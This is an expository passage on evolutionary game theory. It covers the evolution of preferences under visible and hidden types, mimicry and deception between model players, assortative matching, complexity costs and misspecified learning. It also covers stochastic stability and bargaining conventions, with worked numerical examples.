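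More information does not always make cooperation possible. For the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperation still fails when players see what both players did in a partner's past meetings. Deterring defection in this game requires more than half of later partners to respond to it. Most defections on record are then punishments by normal players. A defection against a cooperator therefore gives less reason to expect another defection than a defection against a defector does, so players react to the wrong defections. Cooperation becomes possible in every prisoner's dilemma if the record shows only how the partner treated cooperators, because punishing a defector then does not appear on the record.

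*Steady-State Equilibria in Anonymous Repeated Games, II* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) also studies records that show only a player's own past actions, in a large population where new players replace old ones. It considers only strict equilibria, which excludes any that rely on players being indifferent between actions. It also requires that two partners never play an equilibrium when another would be better for both, given their records and what they expect to earn later. This rules out cooperation that depends on partners punishing each other when both would prefer not to.

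If players can recognise one another, they can defect against known defectors and cooperate with everyone else. In *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) find that cooperation can survive a few committed defectors in a large population only if the others can hold a defector's payoff below the population average. The average is also the threshold in the replicator equation, where a strategy's share of the population grows only if it earns more than average. Being able to identify people isn't always enough to keep defectors below it. When members of a large group can contribute to a public good and send money to those who do, a free rider who pays nobody still earns more than the average, so contributions collapse. If the group can fine free riders, contributions can continue.

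## Letting preferences evolve while pairs play an equilibrium

Knowing a partner's preferences can have the same effect as knowing their record, even if the two meet only once. The committed types described earlier, for example, did well when partners could recognize them. In models of indirect evolution, selection acts on inherited preferences instead of actions, and players act rationally on the preferences they inherit.

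Heller and Mohlin (2015), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, credit Thomas Schelling and Robert Frank with the idea that a taste can act as a commitment. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari built it into an evolutionary model in 1992. A later game by Helmut Bester and Güth shows how it works. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton use this game as their running example in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*. Each player chooses a level of effort, and choosing *x* against a partner's *y* earns *x*(*κy* + *m* − *x*). If *κ* is positive, each player's effort helps the other. With *κ* = 0.5 and *m* = 3, players who want only fitness both choose 2 and earn 4 each.

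An altruist who values the partner's fitness at a third of their own chooses 2.18. An ordinary partner sees the altruist's preferences and responds with 2.05, so the altruist earns 4.02. The partner earns even more, but ordinary players mostly meet each other and average 4, so altruists spread. Once everyone is an altruist, each earns 4.22. Possajennikov showed that the stable weight on the partner's fitness is *κ*/(2 − *κ*), which is one third here. When effort hurts the partner and *κ* is −1, the stable weight is minus one third, and these spiteful players earn 0.84 each, where ordinary players would earn 1.

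In these early models, only a single number could evolve. According to Norman, the economist Larry Samuelson raised two questions about them: which preferences would win if all possible preferences could compete, and whether anything but a desire for fitness would survive if partners couldn't see each other's preferences. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya answered both questions.

### A model that allows every preference

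In their model, the fitness game has a finite number of actions, and a type is any way of ranking the game's outcomes. A player may want fitness, care about the partner, favor one action or be indifferent among all outcomes. Members of a large population meet in random pairs. Each player sees the partner's type with probability *p* and otherwise knows only each type's share of the population. Everyone plays an equilibrium given their preferences and information.

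A configuration specifies the types, their shares and what they play. It is balanced if all its types earn the same average fitness, since otherwise the shares would still be changing. To test a balanced configuration, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya add a few entrants of one new type. Incumbents play against each other as before, or nearly so, while entrants and incumbents may play any equilibrium with each other. The configuration is stable if every incumbent type earns at least as much as the entrants, whichever of these equilibria they play.

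### Visible preferences lead to efficiency

Suppose first that everyone sees their partner's type, so *p* = 1. Let *v* be the highest fitness that two players can each get by using the same strategy. This value is 8 in the example game, and 3 in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In a stable configuration, every type must earn *v* in every meeting. The proof uses entrants who are indifferent between all outcomes, so any action is a best reply for them.

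To see that each type must earn *v* with its own kind, suppose that some type T earns less. When entrants meet an incumbent, let them do what T would do. Incumbents care only about actions, so their usual reply to T is still a best reply. When two entrants meet, they play the strategy that gives them *v*. Entrants then do as well as T against incumbents and better than T against entrants, so T earns less overall than the entrants.

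The same must hold between different types. Entrants could play against each incumbent type the way the type that earns the most against it does. If some type earned less than another against the same partner, these entrants would earn more than the incumbents' common average. So in a stable configuration, all types earn the same against any given partner. Since each type earns *v* against its own kind, every other type must also earn *v* against it.

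In the example game, a population playing B can't survive this test, whatever its members want. Indifferent entrants play B with incumbents and A with each other. If entrants make up a share *ε* of the population, they average 6 + 2*ε* while incumbents average 6. Arthur Robson described this manoeuvre in 1990 for players who exchange messages before playing, and called it the secret handshake. Heller and Mohlin recount two objections to Robson's version. The incumbents may already use every available message, which leaves none for the entrants, or they may respond to an unfamiliar message in a way that hurts the sender. In the model of Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, entrants always have an unused type to signal with, and incumbents have no reason to change their action when they meet an unfamiliar type.

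The outcome in which everyone plays A is stable. Suppose every incumbent prefers A whatever the partner does. An entrant who plays B against an incumbent earns 4, and one who plays A earns 8, the same as everyone else. Two entrants paired with each other can't earn more than 8 each, so no entrant does better than the incumbents. The same reasoning shows that any efficient strict equilibrium is stable.

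Visible preferences can even support an outcome that is not an equilibrium of the fitness game. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose players are indifferent between cooperating and defecting when their partner is certain to cooperate, but prefer to defect if there is any chance that the partner will defect. They can cooperate with each other, and they defect against an entrant who defects even occasionally. But this requires that players be exactly indifferent and see each other's preferences perfectly.

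### Hidden preferences lead back to Nash equilibrium

If nobody can see types, each player faces the same mix of actions, whatever their own preferences. Suppose the population's overall play is not a Nash equilibrium of the fitness game. Then some action would earn more than the current average against this mix. Entrants who always prefer that action would earn more than the incumbents, so the configuration is unstable. In *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences*, Ely and Yilankaya (1997) had already concluded that overall play must be a Nash equilibrium in fitness terms when selection acts on the fitness of what people choose.

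When preferences are hidden, every strict equilibrium is stable. If all incumbents are committed to its action, an entrant who plays anything else loses a fixed amount in almost every meeting, and an entrant who plays the same action earns the same as the incumbents. So in the example game, all A and all B both survive when preferences are hidden, but only all A survives when they are visible. Letting preferences evolve selects an equilibrium only if players can learn something about their partners before they act.

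### When players sometimes recognise each other

Between these extremes, the answer depends on the incumbents' preferences as well as on *p*. Suppose each player recognises a partner's type with probability *p*, independently of whether the partner recognises them, and a population of ordinary types plays B. A rare committed player earns 8 when recognised and 0 when not, so their average is 8*p*, which exceeds the incumbents' 6 when *p* is above 3/4. At lower values of *p*, committed types earn more than ordinary types only once their share of the population passes a threshold, which is 25 per cent at *p* = 0.7 and 50 per cent at *p* = 0.5.

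Recognition doesn't help the committed type if the incumbents prefer B whatever their partner does. The secret handshake can still work, but both entrants have to recognise each other to play A together. If only one does, that player earns 0 and the other earns 4. When neither does, they both play B. Two entrants therefore average

8*p*² + 4*p*(1 − *p*) + 6(1 − *p*)² = 10*p*² − 8*p* + 6,

which exceeds 6 only when *p* is above 0.8. Below that, a population committed to B resists any type of rare entrant.

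Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya show that the two necessary conditions also apply when *p* is near, but not at, its extremes. An inefficient pure outcome is unstable if *p* is close enough to 1, and a pure outcome that is not a Nash equilibrium is unstable if *p* is close enough to 0. But a strict equilibrium, which is guaranteed to be stable when types are hidden, can be unstable at every positive *p*, as they show with a coordination game.

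Changing the 6 in the example game to 1 has the same effect. All B is still a strict equilibrium, since a player who switches to A earns 0 instead of 1. But when only one of two entrants recognises the other and plays A, the pair now earns 4 in total, more than the 2 it would earn if both played B. One-sided recognition therefore benefits the entrants as a group, whereas it hurt them in the original game. At *p* = 0.1, two entrants average 1.25 when they meet, while incumbents earn 1.

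The signal in this example arrives rarely but is never wrong. *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* (Pardo, 2017) shows that if signals are almost uninformative instead, all strict equilibria are stable, however often players receive them. In the modified game, entrants who mistake incumbents for their own kind one time in a hundred lose 0.01 on average in nearly every meeting, and they gain only in the rare meetings with each other. “Slightly observable” preferences can therefore destabilize all B if signals are rare but accurate, or leave it stable if signals are almost uninformative.

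### Following biases over time

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya call a configuration unstable if even one of the equilibria that might follow entry favours the entrants, which leaves open whether the players would reach that equilibrium. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) is more cautious in its model of how conditional cooperators spread. It fixes the direction of change only where the same type is fitter in every equilibrium, and treats the direction as indeterminate where different types are strictly fitter in different equilibria.

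Norman uses the global game described earlier to avoid the problem. In that game, a pair plays A if their biases toward A add up to more than 2, unless one of them has a dominant action. Suppose everyone has a bias of −5 and so prefers B whatever the partner does. An entrant with a bias of 3.5 plays B with them and earns 6, but two such entrants play A with each other and each earn 8. They gain in the same way as the entrants in the secret handshake, except that they are not indifferent.

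If everyone's bias is above 1 instead, all pairs play A. An entrant with a bias low enough to make both partners switch to B earns 6, while the incumbents earn 8. Norman proves that the set of populations whose biases support the payoff-dominant equilibrium is stable under the replicator equation: a population pushed slightly away from this set stays close and tends to return. A population pushed slightly away from the set that supports the other equilibrium need not stay close. The global game selects whichever equilibrium is risk-dominant for the players. All B is risk-dominant in fitness, but the evolution of biases makes all A risk-dominant for the players who survive.

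The same method gives a more limited result for the prisoner's dilemma. The result depends on the marginal bandwagon property, named by Michihiro Kandori and Rafael Rob, which holds here when defecting gains more against a defector than against a cooperator. The previous section's game with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −3 has this property. If biases toward cooperation in that game lie between 2 and 3, all pairs cooperate. But players with these biases still prefer to defect against a defector, so an ordinary entrant can't exploit them and earns 0.

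Players with biases above 3, however, cooperate with anyone. They earn the same as the others, so their share can drift upward, and if it grows large enough, ordinary defectors can invade. Norman therefore finds a weaker form of stability, in which a slightly disturbed population stays close to cooperation but may not return to where it was. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector, and the stable biases lead to mutual defection. Norman's 2012 paper, which doesn't rely on the global game, still finds strong stability for the efficient outcome in games with common interests, where the same outcome is best for both players.

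### Faked preferences

If a visible preference gets its owner better treatment, others may profit by imitating its outward signs. Robson and Samuelson made this objection in a 2011 survey: "We cannot simply assume that mimicry is impossible". The objection is stronger in some games than in others. In the example game, someone who passes for a committed type and then plays B earns 4 instead of 8. In the prisoner's dilemma, someone who passes for a conditional cooperator and then defects earns 5 instead of 3.

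Heller and Mohlin let the ability to deceive evolve together with preferences. Each type has a level of cognitive sophistication, and higher levels carry a larger fitness penalty. A player at a higher level sees the true preferences of a partner at a lower level and can make that partner believe anything about what the player will do. Only partners at the same level see each other's true preferences.

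Even with deception this powerful, stable populations play efficiently in almost all games, because entrants at the same level as an inefficient incumbent type can still recognise each other and use the secret handshake. To survive deception, an outcome must also be a Nash equilibrium. All A is stable in the example game, because a clever entrant that meets someone committed to A can earn at most 8, and its sophistication reduces its net payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, universal cooperation is not stable, because a deceiver earns 5 against each cooperator. Universal defection is inefficient, so that game has no stable configuration.

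This depends heavily on whether players at the same level can observe each other's preferences. When Heller and Mohlin assume they can't, any strict equilibrium can be stable, including all B. Their model explains how players at different levels deceive one another, but the modeller still chooses whether those at the same level can recognise each other, and that choice determines whether all B survives. *Interactive Alignment* points out that in populations of AI agents, designers may be able to choose how visible preferences are.

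The efficiency result also requires that players care only about actions, not about who their partner is. Florian Herold and Christoph Kuzmics dropped this restriction in 2009. They found that if types are visible, almost any symmetric outcome can be stable as long as it gives players more than the most they could earn against a partner trying to minimize their payoff. In the example game that threshold is 4.8, the most anyone can earn against a partner who plays A 60 per cent of the time. Incumbents who play B with each other and this mixture with strangers earn 6, while a rare entrant earns at most about 4.8. The secret handshake fails because the incumbents now treat strangers differently, whatever the strangers do.

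### Partners who meet more often than by chance

Preferences other than a desire for fitness can evolve even when they are completely hidden, if individuals meet their own type more often than they would under random matching. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, measure this tendency with an index of assortativity *σ*. The index is a common type's chance of meeting its own type minus a newcomer's chance of meeting the common type, when newcomers are very rare. It is 0 under random matching and 1/2 for interactions between siblings.

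A rare newcomer therefore meets its own kind with probability *σ*. If it plays *y* while everyone else plays *x*, its average fitness is

(1 − *σ*)*w*(*y*, *x*) + *σw*(*y*, *y*).

Suppose the common type's preferences are exactly this formula. Its members choose the strategy that maximises it, so a newcomer can't find one that earns more. Alger and Weibull call people with these preferences *homo moralis*. Such people put some weight on their own payoff and some on what would happen if everyone acted as they do, and selection makes this second, moral weight equal to the index of assortativity. When the index is 0, only self-interest is left, which agrees with Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's result for hidden preferences.

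In the example game, *homo moralis* values B against B at 6, and A against B at 8*σ*. All B therefore remains an equilibrium until *σ* reaches 3/4, so it survives among siblings. The threshold is the same as for recognising a committed type, because in both cases a rare A player needs at least three quarters of its partners to play A, whether they do so because they recognise it or because they are A players themselves.

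Moral preferences differ from altruism here. A player who values the partner's fitness as much as their own still prefers playing B against B, where the total is 12, to playing A against B, where it is 4. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) reports that selection for concern about others can produce robust cooperation in every class of two-strategy game, even if partners meet only once. In a coordination game, though, such concern doesn't remove the worse equilibrium, so something else must move altruists away from B.

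### Partners who choose each other

Players in Alger and Weibull's model have no say in whom they meet, but Wang and Wu (2023), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, let them choose their partners. An outcome is stable in Wang and Wu's model if each pair plays an equilibrium and no two players could both do better by leaving their partners and agreeing on a different equilibrium. The model allows correlated equilibria, in which partners can use a shared random signal to take turns in the better role.

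Under this rule, all B fails immediately in the example game, even if everyone wants only fitness. Any two players earning 6 can pair up, agree on A and earn 8. The conclusion comes from allowing pairs to coordinate and has little to do with preferences. Van Damme and Carlsson's objection to assuming collective rationality applies here too.

Preferences matter more where self-interested partners have no efficient equilibrium to agree on, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Wang and Wu find that a simple concern for efficiency isn't enough in some games. A player who cares only about the pair's total is as content with a split of 1 and 5 as with 3 and 3, and may end up with the smaller share. Two kinds of preference avoid this when types are visible. Morally constrained selfish players insist on efficiency first and then maximise their own payoff. Parochial efficient players value only meetings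 with their own type, and in those they want the highest total.

Only the parochial players keep their advantage when types are hidden. If a morally constrained selfish player proposes a new partnership, someone of another type may accept and then break the agreement, and this risk can lead the player to stay in a bad match. The same risk doesn't deter a parochial player, who gets nothing from a match with another type anyway. Parochial players therefore sort themselves into groups and earn at least as much on average as any competing type. Wang and Wu describe where this sorting ends but not how long it takes, and they assume that searching for a partner is free.

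### The cost of complicated preferences

A secret handshake requires more than always playing B, because an entrant must recognize its own kind and respond to them differently. If this lowers fitness by *k*, entrants with a share *ε* of the population average 6 + 2*ε* − *k* in the example game, so they do better than the incumbents only when *ε* exceeds *k*/2. The same threshold applied to tit-for-tat players when each extra state reduced their payoff.

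DiGiovanni and colleagues draw the general conclusion that complexity costs block the handshake. They also let players commit to a fixed action and ignore their partner's preferences. In a single game like that of Bester and Güth, a fixed action has a lower complexity cost than working out a best reply to each partner. The only evolutionarily stable strategy is then the fixed action of the ordinary equilibrium, so the altruists who earned 4.22 disappear, and everyone chooses an effort of 2 and earns 4.

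The result changes when the same players face many different games. A player who relies on fixed actions needs a separate one for each game, while an altruist can use one parameter, the weight on the partner's fitness, in every game. In numerical experiments by DiGiovanni and colleagues, populations converged to players who were altruistic or spiteful toward their partners once the penalty for each game-specific parameter was large enough. Those experiments cover variants of one game under one evolutionary process, and they assume that players know each other's preferences. They still show that a single game is a poor guide to which preferences survive, since animals and people play many.

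### Mistaken models of the world

A false belief can also act as a commitment. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2025) studies types that are models of the world. Each model allows a range of beliefs, and its adherents adopt the one that best fits their experience. They then choose what they believe maximises their payoff, while selection acts on what they actually earn.

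Their main example is a market with two firms that choose how much to produce. Suppose the price exceeds the unit cost by 12 minus total output. Two firms that understand this each produce 4 and earn 16. Now suppose one firm believes its output lowers the price only half as much as it does, and explains the low prices it sees by assuming that demand is weak. It produces 6 and earns 18, while its better-informed rival cuts back to 3 and earns 9.

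Mistaken firms therefore spread when rare. If every firm comes to share the mistake, each produces 4.8 and earns 11.52, less than if they all knew the truth. But a newcomer who knows the truth earns only 10.24, so informed firms can't spread back into the population.

The most successful mistake against well-informed players resembles an illusion of control, in which people think the result depends only on their own actions. A player of the example game with this illusion might expect 8 from A and 6 from B whatever the partner did, and so would always choose A, as the committed type does. As with preferences, the advantage depends on being recognised. He and Libgober note that if players can't tell who holds which model, those with a mistaken model can't do strictly better than those with the correct one when there is only one game and everyone knows how others play. Both groups face the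 same mix of actions, and those with the correct model choose the best reply to it.

Learning matters more when players don't know which of several games they are in. A fixed false belief commits a player to the same preferences in every game, but a mistaken model that leaves room for learning can commit the player to different preferences in different games. He and Libgober identify conditions under which a flexible mistaken model can outperform the correct model but no fixed belief can.

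Learning also weakens the test against rare newcomers. Suppose that when model X is common, its followers earn more than those of model Y against either kind of partner. If the types were fixed actions, X's followers would then earn more at every share. But followers of Y may learn different things from playing each other than from playing followers of X, and may change their behaviour as their share grows. The entries in the fitness table then change with the shares, and Y's followers can earn more once Y is common. He and Libgober call this a stability reversal.

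Assortative pairing adds a complication because it changes the experience from which each group learns. In *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications*, an earlier version of the work, He and Libgober (2020) show that one model may resist another when assortativity is low or high but not in between. *Misspecified beliefs and the evolution of peer pressure* (2026) finds a related effect on the desire to conform. In that paper, whether people meet others in similar underlying circumstances matters separately from whether they meet others with similar preferences.

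## Adding rare mistakes and counting them

When partners can't see each other's preferences, all A and all B both survive in the example game, just as both pass the ESS test. Both tests consider a single small group of newcomers, but players in a real population keep making errors and experimenting, and occasionally several do so at once. If enough players in an A population switch to B in the same period, B becomes the fitter action, and selection completes the change instead of reversing it. Which equilibrium the population spends most of its time in then depends on how many of these switches it takes to leave each one.

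### Why the starting point stops mattering

Without mutations, all ten players in the example game end up playing A if at least seven start with A, and B otherwise, and they never switch again. Now suppose each player has a small probability *ε* of doing the opposite of what the adjustment process prescribes. The number of A players can then jump from any value between zero and ten to any other in a single period, though some jumps are extremely unlikely.

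This makes the process a Markov chain in which every state can lead to every other. (In a Markov chain, the chances for the next period depend only on the current state.) If the number of states is finite, the share of time the chain spends in each one approaches a fixed number, wherever it started. The population keeps returning to both equilibria, but it may spend much more time at one than the other. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if its share of the time does not shrink to zero as *ε* does. Dean Foster and H. Peyton Young introduced this concept in 1990.

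### Ten students and two computers

Kandori, Mailath and Rob make three assumptions. The first is inertia, meaning that not everyone reconsiders their action in every period. The second is that players are short-sighted, so those who do reconsider pick whatever does better against the current population, without trying to predict how it will change. Inertia makes this more reasonable, because it makes the current population a fair guide to the next one. The third is that each player independently mutates with the same small probability in every period. Apart from mutations, the formal model requires only that the action with the higher average payoff gains players. How fast it gains them does not affect which equilibrium is stochastically stable.

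Their example is a dormitory of ten students, each of whom owns one of two incompatible computers. Students meet in random pairs to work together. Each student in a pair earns 2 if both have the better computer, 1 if both have the worse one, and 0 if their computers differ. A mutation might occur when a student moves out and is replaced by one who bought a computer without knowing what the others use.

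If *z* students have the better computer, their average payoff is 2(*z* − 1)/9 and the others' is (9 − *z*)/9, so the better computer does better once *z* is at least 4. If everyone has the worse computer, four simultaneous mutations are therefore enough to start a move to the better one, while a move in the other direction takes seven. Since seven simultaneous mutations are far rarer than four, the students have the better computer nearly all the time.

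The population selects the better equilibrium here because it is also risk-dominant. Both computers give a payoff of 0 in a mismatch, so the one with the higher payoff in a match also does better against a partner equally likely to have either. Kandori, Mailath and Rob show that in symmetric two-action games with two strict equilibria, a large population selects the risk-dominant one, whether or not it has the higher payoff.

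In the example game with ten players, A earns more than B only when more than 6.2 of them play it, which means at least seven. Leaving all B therefore takes seven mutations, while leaving all A takes four. These counts are the same as in the dormitory, but here they favour all B, which pays 6, over all A, which pays 8.

The long-run shares are easy to work out if everyone adopts the more successful action at once, apart from mistakes. Let *p* be the chance per period that a population with A ahead moves to one with B ahead, and let *q* be the chance of the reverse. Over a long time the population moves equally often in each direction, so A is ahead for a share *q*/(*p* + *q*) of the time. When *ε* is small, *p* is about 210*ε*⁴, because there are 210 ways to choose four players out of ten, and *q* is about 120*ε*⁷. The ratio *q*/*p* is about 0.57*ε*³, which goes to zero as *ε* does. The binomial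 formula gives the exact figures below.

| Mutation rate | Average wait to leave all A | Average wait to leave all B | Share of time with A ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 periods | 1,200 periods | 0.7% |
| 10% | 78 periods | 110,000 periods | 0.07% |
| 1% | 500,000 periods | 860 billion periods | 0.00006% |

B already has an overwhelming lead when players err one time in five. Rarer mistakes make the prediction sharper, but a population that starts at all A then takes much longer to switch to B.

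The number of mutations needed can depend on how players adjust. In a small population, choosing a best reply can give a different answer from comparing average payoffs. If each player chooses a best reply, six mutations can be enough to leave all B. Leaving all A still takes four, so B remains the stochastically stable equilibrium.

### Finding the cheapest tree

With more than two equilibria, the population may move between them by several routes, so comparing the number of mutations needed to leave each one is not enough. The general method has four steps.

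1. Switch off mutations and list the states, or cycles of states, in which the population can settle.
2. For each ordered pair of these, find the cost of the transition, which is the smallest number of mutations that can take the population from the first to the second. Moves that selection makes by itself cost nothing.
3. For each equilibrium, draw trees that lead to it. A tree has one arrow out of every other equilibrium, arranged so that following the arrows from any starting point ends at the chosen one. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its arrows.
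4. Find the cheapest tree. The equilibrium it leads to is stochastically stable, and if several equilibria tie for the cheapest tree, all of them are.

This works because of a theorem about Markov chains. The long-run share of time spent at an equilibrium is proportional to a sum over all the trees that lead to it, where each tree contributes the product of its transition probabilities. A transition that requires *c* mutations has a probability of order *ε*^*c*, so a tree that requires *C* mutations in total contributes a term of order *ε*^*C*. When *ε* is tiny, the tree that requires the fewest mutations contributes more than all the others combined. In the example game with ten players, each tree has only one transition. The tree leading to all B requires 4 mutations, and the tree leading to all A requires 7.

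A game with three actions shows why the routes matter. The table gives the payoff to the player choosing the row.

| | Partner plays X | Partner plays Y | Partner plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| **Y** | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| **Z** | 0 | 5 | 8 |

All X, all Y and all Z are strict equilibria. Z gives the highest payoff and risk-dominates each of the others in pairwise comparisons. In a large population, moving from all X to all Y takes mistakes by 12.5 per cent of players, and moving from all Y to all Z takes 40 per cent. Starting from all Z, Y becomes the best reply once 60 per cent of players switch to Y by mistake, but 37.5 per cent are enough if they switch to X instead. Z does badly against X, while Y earns 5 against both X and Z, so the remaining players switch to Y.

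The tree leading to all Y that needs the fewest mistakes therefore requires them from 12.5 + 37.5 = 50 per cent of the population in total. The minimum for all Z is 52.5 per cent, on the tree that goes from X to Y and then from Y to Z. Reaching all X from either of the others takes mistakes by more than 80 per cent. Y is stochastically stable, although Z beats it in a direct comparison and gives a higher payoff. Without the action X, Z would be stochastically stable. The population hardly ever plays X in the long run, but X still changes the result because mistakes in which people play X make it easier to leave Z.

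H. Peyton Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993) contains a three-action example with the same feature. Kandori, Mailath and Rob's result about risk dominance is therefore limited to two-action games, and extending it to a larger game by comparing equilibria in pairs may give the wrong answer.

### Conventions learned from samples of the past

In each round of Young's model, chance picks one player for each role. Each player sees only a random sample of *k* of the last *m* rounds, treats it as a forecast of what the other side will do, and plays a best reply (Bokrantz 2010, *Nash equilibrium selection by convention*). A convention is a state in which all *m* remembered rounds show the same strict equilibrium. Any sample then shows that equilibrium too, so no player has a reason to depart from it.

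Suppose the players of the example game remember 36 rounds and sample 12 of them. A is the better choice if it makes up more than 60 per cent of the sample. Starting from a convention of all A, five players in the first role mistakenly choose B in successive rounds. Players in the second role may then draw samples that include all five mistakes. They see A in 7 of 12 rounds, or 58 per cent, and choose B. If this happens in 12 successive rounds, players in the first role may draw a sample consisting entirely of those B choices and choose B as well. The population can then reach a convention of all B without further mistakes. Moving from all B to all A takes eight mistakes, because seven A choices in a sample of 12 are still not enough to make A the better reply. Young proved that in two-action games with two strict equilibria, only risk-dominant conventions are stochastically stable.

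This argument works only if the samples are incomplete. Bokrantz describes a game in which two people meet and one has to yield. If exactly one does, that player earns 1 and the other earns √2. Otherwise both earn 0. If players in both roles remember every recent round and all of those rounds were failures, they have seen identical records, so they make the same choice again, fail again, and never coordinate. With partial samples, they see different evidence and may choose differently, which lets a convention begin.

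A small change in the sampling can remove the link with risk dominance. In a variant by Sjaak Hurkens, players may draw the same past round more than once, so a single mistaken B among 36 remembered choices can appear five times in a sample of 12. That happens only about once in 90,000 samples, but the chance does not shrink with the mutation rate. As the mutation rate approaches zero, one mistake is therefore enough to leave either convention, and both are stochastically stable. Because the method counts only mistakes, it can treat two routes as equally easy even if one requires a far more unusual run of samples.

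### Splitting a sum of money

In a second paper from 1993, Young applied the model to bargaining. Two players, one from each of two populations (say, landlords and tenants), each demand part of a fixed sum. If the demands add up to no more than the sum, each player gets what they asked for. Otherwise both get nothing. Any way of dividing the whole sum can be a convention.

Suppose the sum is 100 dollars, people demand whole dollars, and the convention gives landlords 70 and tenants 30. If some tenants mistakenly demand 31, a landlord who asks for 70 gets nothing from them, while one who asks for 69 gets it from every tenant. The landlord lowers the demand to 69 once more than one in 70 sampled tenants has made the mistake. If some landlords mistakenly demand 71, a tenant lowers the demand to 29 only when more than one in 30 sampled landlords has done so, because a dollar is a larger share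 of 30 than of 70. It therefore takes fewer mistakes to move the split toward equality than away from it. Mistakenly demanding too little has much less effect. A landlord would raise the demand from 70 to 71 only if more than 70 in 71 sampled tenants had demanded 29 or less.

If both sides sample equally many deals and care only about money, the even split is the hardest to upset: it takes mistakes by one person in fifty on either side. From every other split, the move that needs the fewest mistakes leads toward the even split. Together these moves form the tree with the fewest total mistakes, because it leaves out only the exit from the even split, which needs more mistakes than any other exit.

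The even split is an instance of the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains in utility. If the tenants' utility is the square root of their money, an extra dollar raises their utility by a smaller proportion, so they give way more easily. Both the Nash solution and the count of mistakes then give them about 33 dollars. Better information increases a side's share. If landlords sample twice as many past deals as tenants, it takes twice as many mistakes to make up the same proportion of their sample, and they end up with about two thirds of the money. In *Evolution, Bargaining, and Time Preferences*, Robles (2003) adds patience to the model and finds that each side's discount factor also acts as a bargaining weight.

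Young's bargainers never consider that the other side is also responding to the past. Sáez-Martí and Weibull (1999), in *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model*, let some of them play a best reply to the other side's best reply. This helps these bargainers in some cases, but the Nash solution survives if everyone is equally well informed about past play.

The rules of the bargain matter more. In a contract game, both sides must name exactly the same split or get nothing. Landlords then switch after the fewest mistakes when tenants mistakenly offer them almost everything, so the number of mistakes needed depends on how the landlord's current share compares with the best possible one. The contract that takes the most mistakes to upset, known as the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, gives each side the same fraction of its highest possible utility. Tenants with square-root utility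 get about 38 dollars under this solution, compared with 33 under Nash's. Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2010) confirm that the standard model selects the Kalai-Smorodinsky contract, and show that the Nash solution returns if people err only in their own favour.

### A quicker test

Listing all the trees becomes laborious when there are many equilibria. Ellison (2000) offers a shortcut based on two numbers. The radius of an equilibrium is the smallest number of mutations that can take the population out of its basin of attraction. The coradius is the smallest number that is enough to bring the population into the basin from every state outside it. If the radius exceeds the coradius, the equilibrium is the only stochastically stable one.

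This is because the population stays at the equilibrium for a time on the order of 1/*ε* raised to the power of the radius, and after leaving returns within a time on the order of 1/*ε* raised to the power of the coradius. If the radius is larger than the coradius, the time spent away becomes negligible compared with the time spent at the equilibrium as *ε* shrinks. With ten players in the example game, all B has a radius of 7 and a coradius of 4. In the three-action game, all Y has a radius of 40 per cent of the population and a coradius of 37.5 per cent. The radius is larger in both games, so these two comparisons are enough to select all B and all Y, as the trees did.

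The test also extends risk dominance to larger games. An action is half-dominant if it is the best reply whenever at least half of partners play it, whatever the others do. In a large population, mutations by half the players are then enough to reach the equilibrium where everyone plays that action from any starting point, while leaving it takes mutations by more than half. The equilibrium's radius exceeds its coradius, so it is stochastically stable. In a two-action game, half-dominance and risk dominance are the same. The three-action game has no half-dominant action. Z fails because a player whose partners are evenly divided between Z and X earns 4 with Z and 5 with Y.

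Ellison's second idea is that a population can make a large change quickly if it can pause partway. *Symbiosis emergence and abandonment in nature* (Levin and Loch-Temzelides, 2025) uses this idea to study plants that trade carbon for nutrients with fungi. In one example, each of twelve plants either takes part in this trade or doesn't. Taking part is fitter when more than five plants do it and less fit when fewer than three do. With three, four or five participants, both strategies are equally fit, so the population stays where it is until the next mutation.

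Leaving full participation takes seven mutations. Going from no participation to the basin of full participation takes six, but they need not happen together. After the first three, the population can rest at three participants, then at four, then at five, and each further step needs only one mutation. Ellison's modified coradius subtracts the radius of each resting place from the six. There are three resting places, each with a radius of 1, which leaves 3. Levin and Loch-Temzelides arrive at 4, which is also below seven, so the conclusion is the same. Under the theorem as stated in Norman (2003), *Step-by-Step Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, a modified coradius of 3 gives a wait of order 1/*ε*³ instead of 1/*ε*⁶. At a mutation rate of one in a hundred, that is a million periods instead of a trillion.

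The history of the symbiosis broadly fits this picture. A reconstruction covering about 3,000 species of seed plants found that direct moves between full partnership and no partnership were rare. Plants in the partial state moved to full partnership 4.23 times per million years and to no partnership only 0.054 times. But the model has resting places only because it makes the two strategies exactly equally fit over a range of participation. If one were even slightly fitter there, selection would move the population through that range without stopping.

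Switching costs can create resting places more robustly, and this can help the population to change sooner. Suppose players of the example game change action only if the other one earns at least 1 more on average. In a population of forty, any number of A players from 21 to 28 is then a resting place, so the population can start to leave all A after 12 simultaneous mutations instead of 16. At a mutation rate of 10 per cent, the average wait for that first jump is about 2,600 periods, compared with about 1.7 million to leave all A without the switching cost.

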